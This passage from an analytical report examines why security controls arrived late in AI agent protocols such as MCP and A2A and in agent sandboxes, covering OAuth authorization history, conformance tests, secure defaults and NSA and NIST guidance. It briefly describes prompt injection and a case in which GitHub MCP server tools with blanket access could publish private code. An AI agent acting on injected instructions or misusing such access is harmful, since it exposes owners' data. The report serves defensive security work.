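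Testing the assembled system would give better evidence. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a sandbox and introducing faults such as delayed replies, corrupted messages and missing sub-agents. For the shared account, a tester could leave €6,000 in the day's budget and have both orchestrators request €5,000 at the same time. The ledger should approve exactly one request. The tester could then stop one orchestrator and check that all its sub-agents stop too.

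Such tests become more expensive with more agents, because the number of possible states grows rapidly and the same starting point can lead to different results. If the agents belong to different organisations, each organisation would also have to bring its agents into a shared test environment. Reid and colleagues report that several initiatives are building these environments. Until one is available, a company can test its agents against imitations of its partners' agents, but the results will be only as reliable as the company's guesses about how those agents behave.

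## Is protection added too late, and why?

Most of the controls described so far were added to agent systems after people had begun to depend on them. MCP's first version, in November 2024, had no authorization, and its maintainers were still closing gaps in July 2026. One view is that this was a preventable design failure, because web developers had known for years how to protect a server. The opposing view is that nobody can tell which controls a new technology needs until people use it, so early rules will often be wrong.

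These views imply different histories for each control that was added late. If the delay was preventable, the fix should have existed before MCP did, and an expert reading the specification should have noticed the gap. If people had to use the protocol first, the need for the control should have become clear only in running systems.

### MCP's authorization through five versions

The *Overview* for the first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) states that authentication and authorization are "not currently part of the core MCP specification", though clients and servers could agree on their own methods. The second version, released less than five months later, added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

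That framework's text and diagrams showed the MCP server handling authorization itself, so the developer of a payment server might also have to write the software that logs employees in and issues their tokens. Eight days after the version's date, Parecki (2025) objected in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that OAuth separates the authorization server, which issues tokens, from the resource server, which only has to accept or refuse them. den.dev's *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec* adds that developers had to build parts of OAuth from scratch, although most are not security experts, and proposes making an established login provider the normal choice. The third version adopted the separation, so MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens, as Parecki (2025) announced on the day of its release.

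The table follows authorization through the official changelogs and compares each change with what was available in November 2024.

| Version | Change to authorization | Did the remedy exist before MCP? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | Yes, OAuth was in wide use |
| March 2025 | Optional procedure based on OAuth 2.1 | Yes |
| June 2025 | Servers stop issuing tokens, and clients must name the server a token is for | Yes, the standard for naming the server dates from 2020 |
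| November 2025 | A published client file becomes a recommended way to register, and clients can request wider permissions in steps | Not as a finished standard, in the case of the client file |
| July 2026 | Clients check who issued an authorization code, and dynamic registration becomes deprecated | Yes, the standard for the issuer check dates from 2022 |

Most of these remedies were available from the start, which supports the view that the delay was preventable. The reason for requiring clients to name the server was also already known. According to Model Context Protocol, the rule prevents malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, which was also the purpose of the 2020 standard. One exception is the metadata document that clients use to find the right authorization server, because its format became a standard only in April 2025. MCP could therefore have had a working login in its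 first version, though it would have differed slightly from the current one.

### A2A, Claude Code and Codex

A2A's history is similar, although Google designed it from the start for agents belonging to different companies. Google released the protocol in April 2025, and a month later its *What's new with Agents* announced version 0.2, which standardised authentication. Version 0.3, which Surapaneni and Stephens (2025) announced on 31 July, gave agent cards a field for signatures. But according to Ghumare, the protocol did not specify exactly how to produce and check a signature until version 1.0, about eight months later. Until then, two companies could both sign their cards and still be unable to check each other's signatures.

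Version 1.0 also removed two old OAuth flows, implicit and password, and added support for PKCE, as Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* explains. OAuth's security guidance had advised against both flows in January 2025, before A2A's release, so here too the designers could have known to avoid them before anyone used the protocol.

The record for agent frameworks is more mixed. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and announced its sandbox that October, but in May 2026 users still had to turn it on. OpenAI released Codex's command-line version in April 2025 with a sandbox on macOS from the first day. The two companies were competing for the same customers and knew about the same threats, so shipping without a sandbox was a choice. But Codex had a sandbox early only where the operating system supplied a suitable mechanism, and Windows users had to wait for OpenAI to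 build one. Controls seem to arrive sooner when developers can use an existing mechanism, such as OAuth.

### One user on one machine

The usual explanation is that MCP added protection late because it was first used locally. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, describes the original setup as a single AI application talking to a server on the same computer. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* likewise describes users downloading servers and running them locally. A local server already has the permissions of the person who starts it, so a login would add little.

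Running servers locally is a good reason to have no login on a laptop, but a weaker reason to leave login out of the protocol, because the November 2024 version of MCP also let clients reach servers over HTTP. The designers provided for remote servers but not for protecting them. The explanation doesn't apply to A2A, because an agent at another company doesn't run locally.

### Competition for adoption, and who pays for a failure

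Ross Anderson (not the Anderson of the 1972 report) gave an economic explanation for late protection in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Many software products become more valuable as more people use them, so the first product to attract a large following tends to keep it. A vendor in such a market gains by releasing early, making its product easy for developers to build on, and adding security later. Anderson argued that shipping at once and getting things right by version 3 was rational for the vendor, however bad the result for its customers.

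MCP fits this account rather well. It spread quickly while its login was missing or faulty, and, as in the account, the third version corrected the worst mistake. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) finds that MCP's rapid spread "has outpaced the development of its security model". But none of this establishes a motive. The changelogs would look the same if the designers had simply not thought about remote attackers, and no public record shows that they weighed a login against faster growth.

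Competition can also lead developers to add controls. Jaiswal reports that some organisations could not adopt MCP without central control over which servers their employees connected to. These customers had the strictest requirements and arrived late, so it was only then that the maintainers added Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that lets a company's IT department grant access through its own login system.

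Anderson also argues that a party that can prevent fraud is more likely to do so when it has to pay for the losses. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless it could prove that the customer was cheating, while in Britain the customer usually had to prove that the bank was wrong. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks.

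With agents, the loss often falls on someone who could not have fixed the fault. If a payment goes to a fraudster because an SDK lacks a check, the paying company loses €4,800 and the SDK's maintainers lose nothing. The NSA's document describes a similar real case, in which users of the GitHub MCP server gave its tools blanket access to their repositories, the folders where developers keep code. The tools could then read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. Broad access made the server easy to set up, and the owners of the private code bore the risk. The case is consistent with Anderson's argument, but incentives may not be the whole reason, because narrow permissions also take more work to design.

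### Duties that fall between parties

Controls are built late when everyone expects someone else to build them. AgentThread found duties that nobody owns between protocols, and such duties also exist inside MCP. The NSA gives the example of idempotency, which means that carrying out the same request twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. MCP does not enforce idempotency and leaves it to the underlying message formats. In practice the duty falls to developers, who may overlook it.

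The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol makes it more important for developers of payment servers to guard against duplicate payments. Suppose a server sends €480 to a supplier and the connection breaks before the client receives the response. Earlier versions let the client resume the broken response stream. The new version removes that feature, so the client must send the request again with a new request ID. The server can't recognise the repeat from the new ID, so it will pay another €480 unless its developer has added another check, such as refusing a second payment for the same invoice number. The change made servers simpler to run, but it shifted responsibility for preventing duplicates to developers, who may not have read about it in the changelog.

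### Threats that nobody yet understood

This explanation is the most favorable to the designers. The NSA's description of MCP's new attack paths as largely "not well-traced" gives it some support. However, prompt injection already topped OWASP's 2023 list of risks for language-model applications, more than a year before MCP's first version. The threat was known, but there was no remedy that a protocol could require. CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection, appeared in 2025, and agents that use it still complete fewer tasks.

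Knowing about a threat doesn't guarantee that developers will protect against it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) surveyed 100 peer-reviewed papers about agents for security work. Of the systems in those papers, 95% could run fully autonomously, but only 13% had a guardrail layer and only 13% had any step for human review. Their builders were working on security, so ignorance of attackers is unlikely to explain the shortage. Many of the systems were probably prototypes, which need fewer safeguards than products. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) reports a similar shortage among agents that analyse data, including sensitive company data. Over 90% of the systems it surveyed had no explicit mechanisms for security, privacy and compliance.

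*The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied how people who make agent products perceive and prioritise risks. One AI engineer in customer support included unauthorized use and untraceable actions among the risks. A research scientist in information technology named attacks on agents' external resources and the sharing of confidential information with tools. These individual answers show that some developers recognise the risks, but not how many do or what they built in response.

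Researchers may also be working on the wrong remedies, or at least on ones that companies don't want. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compared 59 academic papers with 21 production systems and 26 security plugins. It found that researchers had done little work on the mechanisms used in products, while the approaches they preferred had not been deployed. A company that wants protection today therefore has little evidence about the controls it can buy.

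The case for waiting is strong for injected text, because people are still learning which defences work and what drawbacks they have. It is much weaker for logins and tokens, because the fixes were public and an outside reader found the main mistake in eight days.

### The cost of adding protection late

The most visible problem with adding protection late is breaking changes. Programs written for version 0.3 of A2A could not read version 1.0 messages without a compatibility mode. The stable JavaScript SDK for 1.0 came out on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final. If the firm that checks suppliers had built its agent with that SDK, it would have had to wait or write the new message handling itself. In a talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), two A2A maintainers describe the breaking changes as unavoidable.

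Only some of these changes were made for security. A2A renamed its task states and changed its message format for other reasons, and MCP dropped sessions mainly so that companies could run servers at scale. Adding protection late gives developers more changes to make when many products already depend on the old behaviour.

New protections also don't reach servers that still run older versions of a protocol. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) described MCP's June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November version. Servers had had only two months to upgrade, but some never will. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. Agents that connect to an unmaintained server have no way to make it adopt new rules.

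Under MCP's new policy, even a feature that the maintainers have decided to abandon stays in the protocol for at least twelve months after it is deprecated. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists dynamic registration for removal no earlier than the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. It may stay longer, because the date only makes it eligible for removal. An older way of sending MCP messages over HTTP was deprecated in March 2025 and was still on the list in July 2026.

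The twelve months are a reasonable compromise for most features, since developers need time to move. They are harder to defend for dynamic registration, given the flaws described earlier, but removing it at once would lock out clients whose authorization servers support nothing newer. A company that controls both the client and the authorization server can turn the method off now.

### The cost of a rule made too early

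Dynamic registration is also the best example for people who warn against early rules. MCP sensibly recommended it in March 2025 because it let a client register automatically with a server it had not used before. Without it, according to the authorization text from Model Context Protocol (2025), developers had to build an identifier for each such server into the client, or users had to register the client and enter the details themselves.

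Dynamic registration worked badly in practice. Authorization servers rejected registrations from desktop and command-line programs because those programs receive the server's response at an address on the user's computer. In November 2025, Model Context Protocol recommended the published client file as another way to register. The July 2026 version repaired dynamic registration by making clients state what type of application they are, but also deprecated it. A developer who adopted dynamic registration as soon as it was recommended would have built it, repaired it and started to replace it within 16 months. Ignoring the recommendation would have saved most of that work.

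Those 16 months support waiting, but only for this kind of rule. The trouble with desktop programs came from how existing authorization servers behaved, which was hard to predict from the text. Anyone who knew OAuth well could see the other error of March 2025, in which MCP servers issued their own tokens. A review by such people before publication would have prevented it, with no need to wait for users to gain experience.

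MCP has since used a third approach for tasks, a feature that lets a client follow long-running work. The November 2025 version introduced tasks and labelled them experimental, so nobody had to treat the first design as settled. After developers tried them, the maintainers redesigned tasks and moved them into an optional extension. New security controls could start the same way, but until they became standard they would protect only those who turned them on.

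### Conformance tests and secure defaults

A conformance test is a program that checks whether software follows a specification. MCP had none for its SDKs until 23 January 2026, according to Model Context Protocol. Before that, SDK maintainers worked from the written specification and could interpret the same sentence differently. *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses* (Carleton, 2026) describes tests that run real SDKs through scenarios, including OAuth logins and the discovery of authorization servers.

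Model Context Protocol's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs* now requires someone to write a conformance test scenario before a change to the protocol's observable behaviour becomes final. A separate file must match every MUST and SHOULD with a check or give a reason for leaving it out. The maintainers expect that writing the test will also expose unclear wording while it is still easy to fix. This could catch, before release, a mistake that would otherwise take a year to surface.

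The requirement does not apply to changes that were final before it took effect, so the older authorization rules may have no test unless a volunteer writes one. It also exempts software-hardening advice that does not affect the messages. And it only requires tests for rules that exist, so it would not have led to a login in the first version of MCP.

The tests have already exposed missing protections. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports an official audit of the PHP SDK in August 2026. The server side passed all 67 tests. The client side passed 10 of 50, failing 38 of the 39 authorization scenarios that counted, along with two other tests. The issuer check was among the missing parts, so a PHP developer who relied on the SDK would not have had it. The SDK's maintainers had themselves listed all the authorization failures and made fixing them their first priority.

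Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* turns such test results into a public rating. The top tier requires an SDK to pass every applicable test and the second requires 80%, while the third has no minimum. A single percentage doesn't show which tests failed. With 50 client scenarios, an SDK could fail ten and still reach the second tier, even if all ten concerned authorization. A separate pass mark for security tests would fix this with little extra work.

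Secure defaults protect even developers who never look at a rating. Smithery, where all the servers required authentication, is an example of how well this can work. A2A's SDKs offer weaker protection because they include functions for signing agent cards and checking signatures but leave developers to connect them. Ghumare recommends that a team taking only one measure check signatures. An SDK that rejected unsigned cards by default would make that advice unnecessary, but it would also reject all partners who hadn't started signing their cards.

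### Official guidance, and whom it binds

The NSA (2026) published guidance on MCP on 20 May 2026, 18 months after the protocol's first version. The guidance compares MCP with early web protocols, which also left much of their security to implementers, and concludes that MCP's security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". Its recommendations go beyond MCP's own rules. It recommends that messages carry signatures, expiry times and protection against replay, that each tool's output be treated as untrusted input to the next step, and that companies scan their networks for unauthorised MCP servers.

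The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many of the US government's technical standards, is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) asked the public how to identify agents, authorize them, audit their actions and limit prompt injection, with answers due by 2 April. It also launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and in November Galluzzo (2026) presented the feedback and NIST's next steps in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. MCP published a new version between the draft and that talk, so a NIST standard may well describe practices that developers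 have already settled on or abandoned.

OWASP publishes faster because its lists collect known risks and do not have to specify a design. The lists are useful as checklists, but a developer can read that prompt injection is the leading risk and still not know what to build.

| Document | Status | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's MUST rules | Condition for claiming to conform | The product does not conform, but it still runs |
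| MCP's SDK tiers | Apply to official SDKs | The SDK may drop a tier after four weeks of failed tests |
| The NSA's document | Recommendations | No direct penalty |
| NIST's concept paper | Draft for public comment | No direct penalty |
| OWASP's lists | Voluntary | No direct penalty |

None of these documents makes a vendor pay for an insecure product. A buyer can change that by writing security requirements into a purchase contract, which would give the vendor a reason to act before release. This is close to the remedy Anderson's argument implies, since the vendor would lose the sale or owe damages. This approach works best for large customers, because a small company usually has to accept the vendor's terms.

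Such a contract should name specific behaviours, because a general promise to follow best practice is hard to enforce and a tier can hide failed authorization tests. For a payment server, the buyer could require that it refuse tokens issued for other servers and never pay the same invoice twice, both of which are easy to test before signing.
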